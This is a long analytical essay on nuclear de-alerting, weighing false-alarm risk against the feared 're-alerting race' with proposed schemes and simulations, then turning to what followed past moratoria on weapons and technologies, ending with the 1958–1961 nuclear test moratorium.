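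Bailey and Barish (1998), in *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, a paper from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, report the view that the system worked in the Norwegian incident, since the Russians stepped up readiness in case the attack was real and did not fire. The political scientist Scott Sagan describes a "catch 22 of close calls", in which each incident can count as proof that the safeguards work or as a sign that luck will eventually run out. Sagan thinks accidents are likely, because warning and launch procedures are so complicated and follow one another so quickly that nobody has time to correct an unexpected fault.

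### The objection in four steps

Opponents of de-alerting accept that false alarms are dangerous. They argue that the remedy would create a worse danger in a crisis:

1. A state with de-alerted weapons would put them back on alert as a crisis grew, for fear that its rival would catch it unprepared.
2. The rival would notice and do the same.
3. Whoever finished first could destroy the other side's weapons before they were ready.
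4. This advantage, or the fear of it, would make a first strike more likely than if both sides had stayed on alert.

Ford sets out the whole sequence on behalf of the sceptics, while Bailey and Barish concentrate on its end. They argue that de-alerted weapons that cannot survive an attack make inviting targets, and that once a race began, neither side would know whether the other would stop short of attacking. Obama had campaigned on taking weapons off "hair-trigger alert", but his administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review also warned that lower alert rates could give an adversary "the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete".

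Walter Slocombe, then the US under secretary of defense for policy, had earlier made a similar argument against abolishing nuclear weapons, in testimony published in the U.S. Senate's *The Future of Nuclear Deterrence* (1997). He said that in a grave crisis, every capable state would consider whether to start a secret weapons programme before another state did so first. Abolition is like very deep de-alerting, in which re-alerting would take months or years, so his testimony supports the idea of a race but offers little evidence about missiles that could be ready within a day.

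Ford traces the sceptics' reasoning to 1914. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia could finish mobilising its army, so one power's order to mobilise practically committed the others to war. Both cases involve a fear of acting too late, but the comparison is imperfect because German mobilisation included an invasion of Belgium and Luxembourg, whereas a crew that re-alerts a missile attacks nobody and can stop at any point.

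Leaders might also refuse to race. Bailey and Barish expect that the United States would hesitate because re-alerting would look provocative, and that this hesitation would tempt its rival to strike. They quote Senator Bob Smith, who thought de-alerting would in practice be permanent and said that "we should not expect de-alerted forces to ever again deter aggression". So a president would have to choose between starting a race and staying vulnerable. The worst outcome for either country would be to hold back while the other re-alerted.

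Bailey and Barish's "regeneration-of-arms race" also has a peacetime version. Each side would worry that the other could re-alert faster, so both would practise and streamline the procedure, perhaps cutting corners on safety. If crews got better at putting warheads back, the stock of de-alerted weapons could become more dangerous without growing. Ford adds that both sides would be tempted to keep a few weapons secretly ready.

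### A crisis between forces on alert

Blair replies that today's forces would also race to re-alert. About a third of the weapons are ready to fire, and each side would hurry to prepare many of the rest by loading bombers and sending submarines out of port. He calls the existing postures "prone to break-neck re-alerting" and thinks the risk of launching on a false alarm, already present in peacetime, would rise sharply in a confrontation. De-alerted forces should therefore be compared with current forces that already face both a re-alerting race and a ten-minute deadline.

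Ford quotes the same passage as a concession. He argues that if racing from a third of the force on alert to all of it is dangerous, racing from none should be dangerous too. He also found an earlier essay in which Blair wrote that forces already on alert, combined with well-protected inactive ones, would provide "ballast" in a crisis.

Ford is right that Blair's point does not make a de-alerted crisis calm, but it does show that sceptics cannot simply compare a race with no race. They have to show that starting at a lower alert level adds more danger than it removes, the danger removed being that of a leader with ten minutes to interpret a radar signal. In Ford's account, the two sides are concerned with different periods. Advocates of de-alerting want more time between a warning and a launch, while sceptics worry about the days or weeks before any warning, when leaders with de-alerted weapons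 might feel they had to take a provocative step sooner.

### What the winner of a race would gain

Suppose two states each have 1,000 warheads, all stored in ten depots. If one secretly readied 20 warheads, it could aim two at each of its rival's depots and might face no retaliation. But if the rival kept 500 of its warheads on submarines at sea, those would survive the attack, and re-alerting first would gain the attacker very little.

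Both sides of the debate see a danger in storing warheads at a small number of sites. Bailey and Barish warn that an enemy could then cripple American retaliation with a few weapons. Blair, who recommends de-alerting, warns that a secret breakout by a few weapons could threaten an entire stockpile held in depots. He would allow such storage only under strict conditions and prefers schemes that keep the weapons dispersed.

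*Nuclear Weapons and the Myth of the "Re-Alerting Race"* (Wright, 2016) bases its reply on the second case. David Wright, a physicist then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that the United States would have no good reason to re-alert its land-based missiles in a crisis, because its submarines would deter an attack without them, and that there is no race if nobody re-alerts. He quotes General Eugene Habiger, a former head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2016 that the alert status of these missiles should be lowered. Bailey and Barish had relied on Habiger in 1998 for the view that Russia's nuclear security was excellent.

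Wright makes a strong case for what a president ought to do, but a frightened president might not do it. The argument is also about American forces. Russia has depended more on land-based missiles and has kept fewer of its submarines at sea, so it might have more reason to re-alert.

Bailey and Barish also object that a submarine is survivable only if it carries everything it needs to fire. If de-alerting left the warheads or launch components ashore, the boat would have to surface or return to port to collect them, where an enemy could find it. If the launch codes were removed, the boat would have to wait for a long message over a very slow radio link that an attack might have destroyed.

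The communications problem is not limited to one scheme. If Blair is right that a first strike would destroy the means of giving orders, hidden submarines might survive but never receive one. This weakens the reply based on submarines, and the evidence comes from Blair, a leading advocate of de-alerting. He answers that a force designed to retaliate only after an attack would push governments to protect their command systems. Ford wants governments to protect them anyway, and doing so would help whether or not forces are de-alerted. In *Nuclear "De-Alerting" and Effective Decision Time* (2010), a talk based on his paper, he suggests keeping launch on warning available but making it less attractive through better-protected headquarters and missile defences.

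Another reply comes from a *Foreign Affairs* article co-written by Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked at a research centre of the Russian General Staff. At a United Nations briefing described by Kristensen in *Nuclear De-Alerting Panel at the United Nations*, Yarynich presented the article's conclusion that the United States and Russia could greatly reduce their alert levels without causing instability in a crisis. This contradicts the 2010 review. Blair also co-wrote the article, so it is not independent support for his position. The article's conclusion rests on simulated attacks and counts of the warheads left for retaliation. Such counts can test whether finishing re-alerting first would give a country an advantage, but they cannot predict whether leaders under pressure would trust the result.

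### Seeing the other side re-alert

A re-alerting race requires preparations that the other side can see. Bailey and Barish say that crews could not put warheads back on missiles unseen unless they had designed procedures for hiding it. They also say that inspectors could verify most de-alerting measures only poorly or not at all. These two objections partly conflict when applied to the same measure, because flipping a safety switch will not start a race if a rival cannot tell whether it is on or off.

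Ford treats this as a dilemma. If inspectors can easily verify a measure, each side will quickly learn if the other reverses it, and will hurry to do the same. If they can't, each side will suspect the other of cheating and be tempted to cheat as well. He thinks the worst case might be one in which both sides secretly keep some weapons on alert and each believes the other has none. One might then attack, expecting no retaliation, and be struck back immediately, so that misplaced confidence would cause a war without any re-alerting race.

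Forces that are already mostly on alert can raise their readiness further without attracting much attention. Ford reports Blair's finding that American intelligence apparently missed some Soviet alerts during the Cold War. A side that doesn't notice an alert cannot overreact to it, which counts in favour of keeping forces mostly on alert. But a state that raises its readiness to warn a rival needs the rival to notice.

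### What happened in past alerts

In 1962, after American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, the US Strategic Air Command moved to DEFCON 2, its second-highest level of readiness. It kept about one in eight of its B-52 bombers in the air around the clock. According to Bailey and Barish, about half of its more than 1,500 bombers had already been on constant ground alert that year. The Soviet government announced that it was raising the readiness of its forces, but American intelligence saw little sign that it was rushing to ready its long-range weapons. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, and they needed hours of preparation.

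The Soviet long-range force thus resembled a de-alerted one. Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, later put the American lead in strategic warheads at about 17 to 1 and argued that even this was not a usable advantage, because some Soviet weapons might have survived an American strike. The United States did not strike, but its alert did increase the danger of an accident. On 27 October an American reconnaissance plane strayed over Siberia, and the fighters that took off to protect it carried nuclear missiles because of the alert.

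During the October 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Nixon that Moscow might act alone to stop Israel's advance. The United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3 that night. Ford gives this as an example of an alert meant as a signal. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Politburo's meetings, later wrote that its members decided not to respond in kind. The next day Moscow dropped the idea of sending troops, and the United States soon relaxed its alert.

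In 1983, NATO held an exercise in Europe called Able Archer, in which its staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders raised the readiness of some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence general in Europe, noticed and advised against raising readiness to match. Historians disagree about how alarmed Soviet leaders were.

Three days after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Putin ordered its deterrent forces into a "special regime of combat duty". The defence ministry then reported extra staff at its nuclear command posts. American officials said they saw no change in the weapons themselves. The United States left its own readiness unchanged and postponed a routine missile test so that Russia would not misread it.

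In these cases, the two sides did not respond to each other by raising the alert levels of their long-range nuclear forces step by step. In 1973 and 2022, the side that received the signal chose not to follow. But it could hold back because it already had weapons on alert and others hidden at sea, which is the benefit Ford claims for keeping some forces ready. American bombers have been off alert since 1991, and the United States did not return them to alert in 2022. This is also weak evidence, because its land-based missiles and submarines were ready throughout.

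India and Pakistan come closer to the situation in dispute, because analysts think both store most of their warheads apart from their missiles. In 1999, during fighting around Kargil in Kashmir, American intelligence saw signs that Pakistan was preparing nuclear missiles. President Clinton raised this with Pakistan's prime minister, who denied ordering it, according to Bruce Riedel, an aide who was present. There is no public evidence that India and Pakistan raced to re-alert then or in May 2025, when they exchanged air and missile strikes for four days. But both governments keep such matters secret, so they may have moved warheads without outsiders knowing.

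These alerts are fairly good evidence that a rival does not automatically raise its own alert level in response. They are much weaker evidence about whether a re-alerting race would end in a first strike, because there has not yet been a crisis in which neither superpower had nuclear weapons ready to fire at the start.

### Crises and the years between them

Even if the sceptics are right about crises, they have not shown that de-alerting makes nuclear war more likely overall. They compare the risks only from the start of a crisis, but a false alarm could also cause a war in any of the years before it. This ongoing risk is a state risk, in the terms used earlier.

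Let *a* be the yearly chance of war by mistake that de-alerting removes, *n* the number of years between serious crises, and *e* the chance of war that a re-alerting race adds to each crisis. As long as these chances are small, de-alerting lowers the cumulative risk if *a* × *n* is greater than *e*.

Suppose de-alerting removes only a tenth of the 0.9% yearly chance of inadvertent war that Tang and Kemp cite, or 0.09 percentage points a year, and a serious crisis comes every 25 years. It would then remove about 2.25 percentage points of risk between crises. A re-alerting race that added 1 point to each crisis would be an excess rebound in peak risk, but de-alerting would still lower total risk. A race that added 5 points would make de-alerting a mistake by both peak and total risk.

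Nobody can estimate *e*, and estimates of *a* depend on how one interprets a handful of false alarms. Much of the disagreement between Blair and the sceptics is about these two numbers. *e* should be much smaller under a scheme that leaves armed submarines at sea than under one that puts every warhead in a depot. This sum also leaves out a benefit of staying off alert during a crisis, which is when a false alarm is most likely to be believed.

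### Where governments stand

The United States has kept the position it took in 2010, and its 2018 and 2022 reviews also left land-based missiles on alert. Officials reject the phrase "hair-trigger alert", and an American ambassador told the Conference on Disarmament in 2007 that US forces had never been on it. A US military statement in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Changing World of Nuclear Deterrence* warns that reducing alert status "in isolation" can weaken the credibility of the forces. That wording leaves some room for reductions as part of a wider agreement, but the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

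| State | Usual readiness, as far as outsiders know |
|---|---|
| United States | Nearly all land-based missiles and several submarines on alert, bombers off alert |
| Russia | Most land-based missiles and some submarines on alert |
| Britain | One submarine always at sea, normally at several days' notice to fire |
| France | At least one submarine always at sea, no land-based missiles |
| China | Long kept most warheads apart from missiles, now building silos and early-warning systems |
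| India and Pakistan | Most warheads probably apart from missiles |
| Israel and North Korea | Not disclosed |

China is moving towards higher nuclear readiness. The US Defense Department reports that China is developing the ability to launch on warning, which would bring its posture closer to those of the United States and Russia.

At the United Nations, most states favour lower readiness. The NZ Herald reported that New Zealand co-sponsored an early resolution asking for all nuclear weapons to come off "high alert", and that the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it over American, British and French objections. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject in December 2007, and New Zealand submitted another in 2010.

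The First Committee's list for 2024 contains no resolution devoted to operational readiness, but it includes India's regular resolution on "reducing nuclear danger", which calls for de-alerting among other steps. The General Assembly adopted it by 124 votes to 50, with 11 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024). Most of the votes against came from the United States and its allies. These resolutions are not binding. The committee usually votes in late October and early November, so it had not voted on its 2026 resolutions by early October.

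## De-alerting schemes designed to avoid a re-alerting race

The objection to de-alerting holds only if re-alerting first gives a large advantage. An agreement cannot stop leaders from being frightened, but it can reduce that advantage, and the better schemes are designed to do so.

### Off alert, or on the way out

A government may remove a warhead from a missile either to keep the missile at lower readiness or to get rid of it. Karas (2001), in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, distinguishes the two cases by purpose, since the technical steps overlap. A de-alerted weapon still has a place in some war plan, and its owner may legitimately put it back on alert. *Deactivation* is the first stage of eliminating a weapon its owner has decided to give up. Karas wrote the study in 1998 at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The year before, Presidents Clinton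 and Yeltsin had agreed to deactivate the missiles that a planned treaty, START II, would abolish.

Neither side has much reason to race to restore weapons that it has already declared unnecessary. But deactivated weapons remain part of the latent stock until they are destroyed. Karas suspected that Russia saw its deactivated missiles partly as a hedge, because it could not build new ones as fast as it wanted and the United States could put many stored warheads back on its missiles.

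Deactivation and de-alerting both happened in 1991. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush took all American strategic bombers off alert, along with 450 Minuteman II missiles that the United States already planned to retire under the START I treaty. Eight days later, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev ordered Soviet bombers' nuclear weapons into storage and took 503 long-range missiles off alert. Standing down the Minuteman IIs was deactivation, and the Air Force retired them over the following years. Standing down the bombers was de-alerting, because both countries kept them for possible nuclear use.

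*Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, lists further steps. NATO lengthened the readiness time of its nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe from minutes to weeks in 1995, and to months in 2002. In 1997 the US Air Force ended the B-1B bomber's nuclear role but kept a plan to restore it within six months. Fear of re-alerting had not prevented such decisions. General Colin Powell warned that loading nuclear weapons back onto ships in a tense period could send an exaggerated signal, but two years later he ordered their removal from the surface fleet.

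Kristensen and McKinzie conclude that none of these steps proved destabilising. That is true, but nobody has had to reverse them in a nuclear crisis, and both countries kept hundreds of missiles ready to fire throughout.

### Five criteria

Karas proposed five criteria for judging a de-alerting measure:

- *Visibility.* Each side can see that the other's weapons are off alert.
- *Expense.* The measure and its inspections are cheap and simple enough for both countries to take part.
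- *Survivability balance.* The measure does not leave either side's forces dangerously exposed to a disarming attack.
- *Timing equivalence.* Both sides need about the same time to re-alert, so neither can strike while the other is still getting ready.
- *Fit with arms reductions.* The measure helps treaty negotiations or at least does not delay them.

He added that measures that separate warheads from missiles should not make the warheads easier to steal. From the criterion on timing, he also drew the rule that "any de-alerting scheme should also have a well-considered re-alerting scheme". Before anyone stands down, designers therefore have to work out how each side would return to alert, in what order and how quickly.

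Karas then tested the main proposals.

| Measure | Time to reverse | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Remove warheads from land-based missiles | Hours to days for one missile, weeks to months for many | Stored warheads are easier to destroy, and Russia complained of the cost |
| Disable missiles' power or guidance | Hours, or days at most | Inspectors may not know whether a missile has a backup part |
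| Block silo doors, for example with rocks | Hours or more per silo | Crews must clear the door for every repair, and Russia's old missiles need many |
| Disable mobile missiles in their garages | Hours | The United States has no such missiles to disable in return |
| Remove warheads from submarines in port | Not estimated | Russia kept most of its submarines in port |
| Keep submarines out of range of their targets | A day or more | Russia could not do the same, because it sent few submarines on patrol and kept them near home |

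He found no measure that convincingly met all the criteria. In most cases, identical rules would have had unequal effects because the two arsenals differed. The United States kept many warheads on hidden submarines, whereas Russia relied on land-based missiles and on submarines that could fire from the pier. Taking the warheads off submarines in port would have inconvenienced the US Navy but disarmed most of the Russian submarine fleet.

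How much this matters depends on what one thinks deterrence requires. Blair believed that a few hundred surviving warheads would deter any plausible attacker. If so, re-alerting first brings little benefit. Kathleen Bailey, one of the critics in the earlier debate, thought that Russia could gain a significant advantage by re-alerting in secret. Karas did not settle the dispute but recommended using the more promising measures to deactivate weapons that START II would eliminate. Russia abandoned that treaty in 2002 after the United States left the agreement limiting missile defences, so the plan was not carried out.

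Karas also sees a possible benefit of de-alerting in a crisis. He imagines two gunslingers at a poker table who have left their guns with the barkeeper. They can still fetch them and fight, but they have time to cool down on the way. But he warns that if nuclear war seems further off, a conventional attack may look safer, and one side may try to seize territory before the other can make a credible nuclear threat.

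### One day against four

Suppose two countries, Fast and Slow, have each de-alerted 200 warheads and stored them in ten depots. Neither has any other nuclear forces. Fast needs one day to make its weapons ready and Slow needs four. Both start re-alerting on Monday morning, so Fast is ready on Tuesday and Slow on Friday.

For three days, only Fast can launch. Fast could destroy Slow's depots with 20 of its 200 warheads and face no nuclear retaliation. It might not need to fire, because it could demand concessions while the threat lasted. If Slow's intelligence services took a day to notice what Fast was doing, the gap would be four days.

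Slow's government would know this in advance. To be ready on the same Tuesday as Fast, it would have to start the Friday before, three days ahead of Fast and perhaps before the quarrel had become serious. Fast would then see its rival preparing nuclear weapons and have a reason to hurry too. Unequal re-alerting times therefore make a strike more tempting and start the race earlier.

Fast's three-day lead is almost useless if Slow has a submarine at sea that carries 40 warheads, that Fast cannot find, and whose crew can receive orders after an attack. Fast can still destroy the depots on Wednesday, but it then faces those 40 warheads. Using a US Defense Department computer program, Kristensen and McKinzie estimated that 37 Russian warheads would cause more than 115 million casualties in American cities.

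Equal re-alerting times are essential when both sides' weapons are exposed, but much less important when each side has some weapons the other can't destroy. They would be hard to arrange in practice. Karas thought the United States could return its bombers to alert within days, much sooner than Russia could put warheads back on its land-based missiles. Blair estimated that reloading all the American land-based missiles would take years, because the Air Force lacked the vehicles, warhead bays and trained crews.

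### Blair's three depths

In 2007 Blair set out de-alerting options that take progressively longer to reverse. The quickest physical step is to set the safety switches in American missile silos and send submarines on patrol without inverters, electronic devices that their launch tubes need. Reversing this for most of the force would take about 24 hours. He also suggested removing prompt launch from the war plans and deleting the missiles' targets, but rated these changes lower because outsiders could hardly check them.

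The next option would take one to three years to set up and days to weeks to reverse. Each country would keep a reserve of about 500 warheads, detached from their missiles but widely scattered. The United States would keep missiles without warheads in 225 silos and the warheads in 225 neighbouring silos. Eleven submarines would carry missiles in some tubes and warheads in others, and air bases would store 143 bomber warheads. An attacker would have to hit hundreds of separate places to disarm its rival, so a small secret force would not be enough. Keeping the warheads on board also partly addresses Bailey and Barish's objection that submarines would have to return to port for them. Moving a warhead between tubes would still be delicate, and a submarine might have to surface to do it.

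Blair's deepest option would move all warheads into depots on land, and re-alerting most of them would take weeks to months. This is the arrangement in the example of Fast and Slow, and Blair would allow it only if five conditions held first:

1. Inspectors can account for every single warhead in storage.
2. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council take part, and perhaps the other nuclear states, since even a small outside arsenal could threaten the depots.
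3. The states have agreed a strict procedure for any country that decides to re-alert.
4. Similar limits may have to cover conventional forces, because a country that was secretly re-arming could use ordinary weapons to slow its opponent down.
5. The depots can withstand a small nuclear attack. The United States could use about a hundred old missile silos.

The re-alerting procedure is the same as Karas's rule. The inspection condition looks hardest to meet. Karas pointed out that a country could arm its missiles with undeclared spare warheads, so inspectors would have to watch the missiles as well as the depots. A few hidden warheads give a greater advantage when other countries have fewer ready, which is why Blair's conditions are strictest for his deepest de-alerting option.

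### Making a first strike cost too much

Because inspection can fail, some designers ask what a country would gain by secretly re-alerting and striking. Kristensen and McKinzie call the re-alerting race a "straw man". They make Blair's argument that forces on alert would race too, and add that even a successful surprise attack would be too dangerous to try.

They illustrate this with two countries, Red and Blue, that each have ten missiles in silos with ten warheads on each missile. Blue strikes first, using only two missiles to send two warheads to every Red silo. Each silo has a 95% chance of being destroyed, so the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. Red therefore has about a 40% chance of keeping at least one missile, with ten warheads for ten of Blue's cities.

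For a leader who expects peace to hold, that risk is far too high. A leader convinced that Red is about to fire would compare that risk with 100 warheads landing on Blue, and might strike. Sceptics worry about leaders in that state of mind, so the 40% figure only partly addresses their concern. Kristensen and McKinzie accept that this arrangement should be avoided, because Blue would still have 80 warheads after using only 20.

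*One Hundred Nuclear Wars* (Blair, Esin and colleagues, 2011) proposes forces meant to avoid a re-alerting race. Its simulations expand on the *Foreign Affairs* article that Yarynich, one of the paper's five authors, presented at the United Nations. The paper divides each country's de-alerted weapons into two groups. The First Echelon consists of an equal number of single-warhead missiles in silos in each country, which crews could make ready within hours. The Second Echelon contains everything else, including submarines, mobile missiles and missiles with several warheads, and would take days to weeks to make ready.

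When missiles carry only one warhead each, a first strike can disarm the attacker more than the victim. Suppose each country has 200 such missiles, and a warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. An attacker that fires all 200 destroys about 160 missiles, leaving the victim with about 40 and itself with no First Echelon.

A country could secretly bring its First Echelon to readiness, but it would gain little. The Second Echelon could do more damage to an enemy's weapons and is very vulnerable while being prepared. But Blair and colleagues assume that each side can watch the other's Second Echelon, so neither could get far ahead. Much of the argument depends on this assumption, which would hold only with inspections.

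The design leaves submarines out of the First Echelon because Russia would not accept the risk. A single warhead can destroy a submarine in port with everything on board, and at sea Russian submarines are more exposed to enemy navies than American ones. The design therefore doesn't depend on Wright's argument that hidden submarines make re-alerting unnecessary for the United States.

Accuracy, explosive power, silo strength and missile reliability are all uncertain, so Blair and colleagues drew values at random from published ranges and ran each simulated war a hundred times. They found that an American warhead was more likely to destroy a Russian silo than a Russian warhead was to destroy an American one, because American accuracy more than made up for Russia's larger warheads. They also argue that leaders should look at the worst runs as well as the average, because a real war would happen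 only once. In the example of 200 missiles, chance alone would leave about 25 to 55 missiles surviving in nearly every run.

They conclude that enough First Echelon missiles survive to deter an attack, as long as missile defences remain limited. If 40 warheads survived and the attacker fired two interceptors at each, with each interceptor having an even chance of success, only about ten warheads would get through. A large defensive system could therefore make a stable de-alerted force unstable without anyone re-alerting.

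The simulation addresses the objection about real advantage but, like the *Foreign Affairs* article, does not show how frightened leaders would behave. McKinzie co-wrote both the simulation and the United Nations study, so neither is independent support for the other. According to Kristensen and McKinzie, most official studies that reach the opposite conclusion are secret, so outsiders cannot check them.

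### Standing down in phases

Governments would take their weapons off alert over time, so the order matters. Karas warned that partial de-alerting could make things worse if the weapons left on alert were more vulnerable than the full force had been. By his reasoning, a plan should begin with silo-based missiles that carry several warheads, since each one is a tempting target and a threat to several of the other side's silos.

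Kristensen and McKinzie worked out a first step in de-alerting the forces of 2012. The United States would take two-thirds of its land-based missiles off alert, and Russia would take off alert all its SS-19s, an old type of missile with several warheads.

| | Missiles on alert before | Missiles on alert after | Warheads on alert before | Warheads on alert after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 446 | 185 | 921 | 660 |
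| Russia | 159 | 127 | 893 | 700 |

With about 700 warheads still ready on each side, neither country would gain much by racing to restore the rest. The step would also bring the two countries' numbers of alert missiles closer together and give inspectors practice. But a president with 660 warheads on alert can still launch them on a false alarm. The early phases are safe because they change little, and most of the benefit comes at the end, when the sceptics' objections are strongest.

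Their plan starts with talks and exchanges of observers, moves on to de-alerting part of the forces by executive order, and ends with a treaty covering all strategic forces. A commission convened by Global Zero (2018), an organisation that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, similarly proposes an executive agreement between the United States and Russia, followed by a multilateral agreement. Blair directed that study too. An executive agreement avoids the slow process of ratifying a treaty. In 1991 Bush chose to bypass negotiations, and he and Gorbachev each announced their own measures without an agreement. A later president can quickly cancel either an executive agreement or a unilateral measure, and re-alerting would then begin with a political decision in peacetime.

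Kristensen and McKinzie argue that a race lasting three months is much better than one lasting three hours, because leaders would have time to think. The example of Fast and Slow suggests that three months would give both governments time to negotiate only if neither could destroy the other's weapons in the meantime. Otherwise, at least one government's weapons would be vulnerable to attack for those three months.

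### States that have kept warheads apart from missiles

In 2012 Kristensen and McKinzie estimated that China had about 240 warheads, Pakistan 100 and India 90, and that none of them normally kept warheads on its missiles. These small arsenals were never on high alert, unlike those of the superpowers, which stood down from it in 1991. The three countries' history can show whether low alert lasts, but it is weaker evidence about re-alerting.

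China is moving away from keeping its nuclear forces on low alert. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) judged in 2024 that China had some warheads on high operational alert for the first time, and in 2025 it estimated the whole arsenal at about 600 warheads. In December 2025 the US Defense Department reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields. Missiles can sit in silos without warheads attached, so outsiders still disagree about how far the change has gone.

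Kristensen and McKinzie report that China developed its newer mobile missiles after its leaders became concerned that American submarines in the Pacific could destroy the missiles in its silos. China's expansion does not seem to have resulted from a race during a crisis, so a rival's high alert can put pressure on a low-alert state over decades of peace. This somewhat supports their view that alert forces make it harder for other countries to keep their own forces off alert, although China may have had other reasons for expanding.

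India has moved less toward keeping warheads on its missiles in peacetime. Its first missile submarine completed a patrol in 2018, and such a patrol is a deterrent only if the warheads are on board. SIPRI noted in 2025 that some of India's newer land-based missiles travel in sealed canisters and might carry their warheads in peacetime. Analysts still generally believe that Pakistan stores most of its warheads separately from their delivery systems. Pakistan has also developed short-range missiles for use against an invading army, and commanders would want to arm those early in a war.

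Karas thought de-alerting agreements would be irrelevant to India and Pakistan, whose forces depended for survival on keeping the location of their parts secret. This secrecy would also make it hard for them to meet his visibility criterion, because inspectors who could confirm that the warheads were in storage would know where they were, and the other side's missile crews might find out too.

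## What followed past moratoria on technologies and weapons

A technology may change a great deal during a moratorium, unlike a missile off alert, which stays the same until its crew restores it. A ban on developing or using a technology seldom stops all the work around it. Engineers may keep improving its inputs, such as engines or materials, so the latent stock at the end is better inputs. Rivals who expect the moratorium to fail may prepare to resume, which leaves a backlog of plans. If the work stops and people and money move elsewhere, the latent stock is smaller than it was at the start.

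### Better inputs and few surges

Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the 2023 essay for AI Impacts, looked for technologies that surged after a pause because their inputs had improved in the meantime. He searched the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database and AI Impacts' Discontinuous Progress Investigation. The first has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's average cost and output over time. The second has 21 case studies, most of which follow record performances. Together they gave him several hundred graphs, which he searched for steady growth, then a halt, then rapid growth back to the old trend. If a graph had that shape, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the halt and whether better inputs had driven the recovery.

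The nearest match was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. The record was broken in 1947, but large gains came only from 1963, when a jet-powered car first took it. It then rose extremely fast for two years. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft during the pause, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. Even so, the record never quite reached the trend projected from 1920–1940, and it soon stalled again. Heninger adds that few people spent much on record-breaking cars. If the technology had mattered more, someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner, making the rise more gradual.

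Optical cables fit the expected pattern better, but no ban or war had held them back. The fourth generation of cable required three improvements at once, so it came late and brought a large gain. Particle accelerators advanced in similar steps as each design reached its limits and another replaced it.

Heninger also looked for bans that governments had completely reversed, and found American Prohibition, which lasted from 1920 to 1933. Production costs might have dropped sharply on repeal, because industry in general had improved greatly and foreign distillers had kept working. He could not find comparable cost figures for the years before and after. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost. This evidence is weak, because repeal came during the Depression, when people had less to spend, and many states kept their own restrictions.

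Finding one near match in several hundred graphs is weaker evidence against surges than it sounds, because most of those technologies never underwent a pause imposed from outside. Heninger does not say how many did, but his examples suggest the number is small. The search shows that surges after imposed pauses are uncommon in the history of technology, partly because such pauses are uncommon.

His explanations are more useful than the count: bans tend to outlast their term, people and money leave, and demand for inputs falls. The coalition that won a ban usually still exists when the ban is due to expire, and it has the advantage of defending existing law against a weakened industry. Investors can return quickly after a ban, but students have chosen other careers, and specialists who left are hard to recruit again. Jet engines were an exception to the loss of demand, because almost none were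 bought for record-breaking cars.

One writer cites nuclear power as a case where nobody expects a surge if regulation is loosened. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules drove construction costs up. Advocates of lighter regulation hope to cut costs by a factor of ten, back to the level of the 1960s. To catch up with the earlier trend of falling costs, they would have to cut costs by a factor of about a million.

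Critics reply that nuclear power does have pent-up capability, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that utilities have hardly built. They concede that the skilled workers and factories are gone, so they expect growth to be slow while the industry rebuilds and then to speed up, without returning to the old trend. This partial catch-up is compatible with Heninger's explanations, because the industry gained designs during the pause but lost people able to build them.

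The critics also cite the navies of the 1920s and 1930s. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships and aircraft carriers, but aircraft went on improving. The United States entered the Second World War with seven large carriers and by 1945 had built about two dozen more, along with over seventy small ones. When Heninger examined the case in response to the critics, one set of tonnage figures seemed to show a surge for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for other great powers. He concluded that the figures were too unreliable to use.

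The war was probably the main cause of the buildup. The treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, but Congress did not order the great expansion of the fleet until July 1940, after France fell. Better aircraft explain the choice of carriers more than the amount spent.

Japan prepared to resume building battleships while the treaty still applied. When it gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, its designers were already working on ships nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed. A shipyard began building the first in November 1937. Such preparation mattered far more in the nuclear test moratorium.

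### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain continued. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when negotiations on a permanent ban were to open in Geneva. All three countries then hurried to finish testing. The United States set off 37 devices in Nevada in the seven weeks before the talks. The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September and exploded two more devices in the first days of November, after the talks had begun, and then all three countries stopped.

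The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had paused nuclear testing through parallel statements rather than a treaty. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

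Weapons laboratories kept working during the moratorium on nuclear testing. American scientists designed warheads on computers and carried out dozens of experiments that released almost no nuclear energy. Soviet scientists also built up a backlog of designs to test. In July 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that testing would resume. The physicist Andrei Sakharov later wrote that he passed Khrushchev a note objecting, and that Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others.

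The Soviet Union announced on 30 August that it would resume testing, and it tested on 1 September. By 4 November it had exploded 59 devices, almost one a day. One of them, on 30 October, was the most powerful bomb ever exploded, equivalent to about 50 million tons of TNT. Its designers built it in under four months, partly by reusing the casing of a bomb that another laboratory had abandoned.

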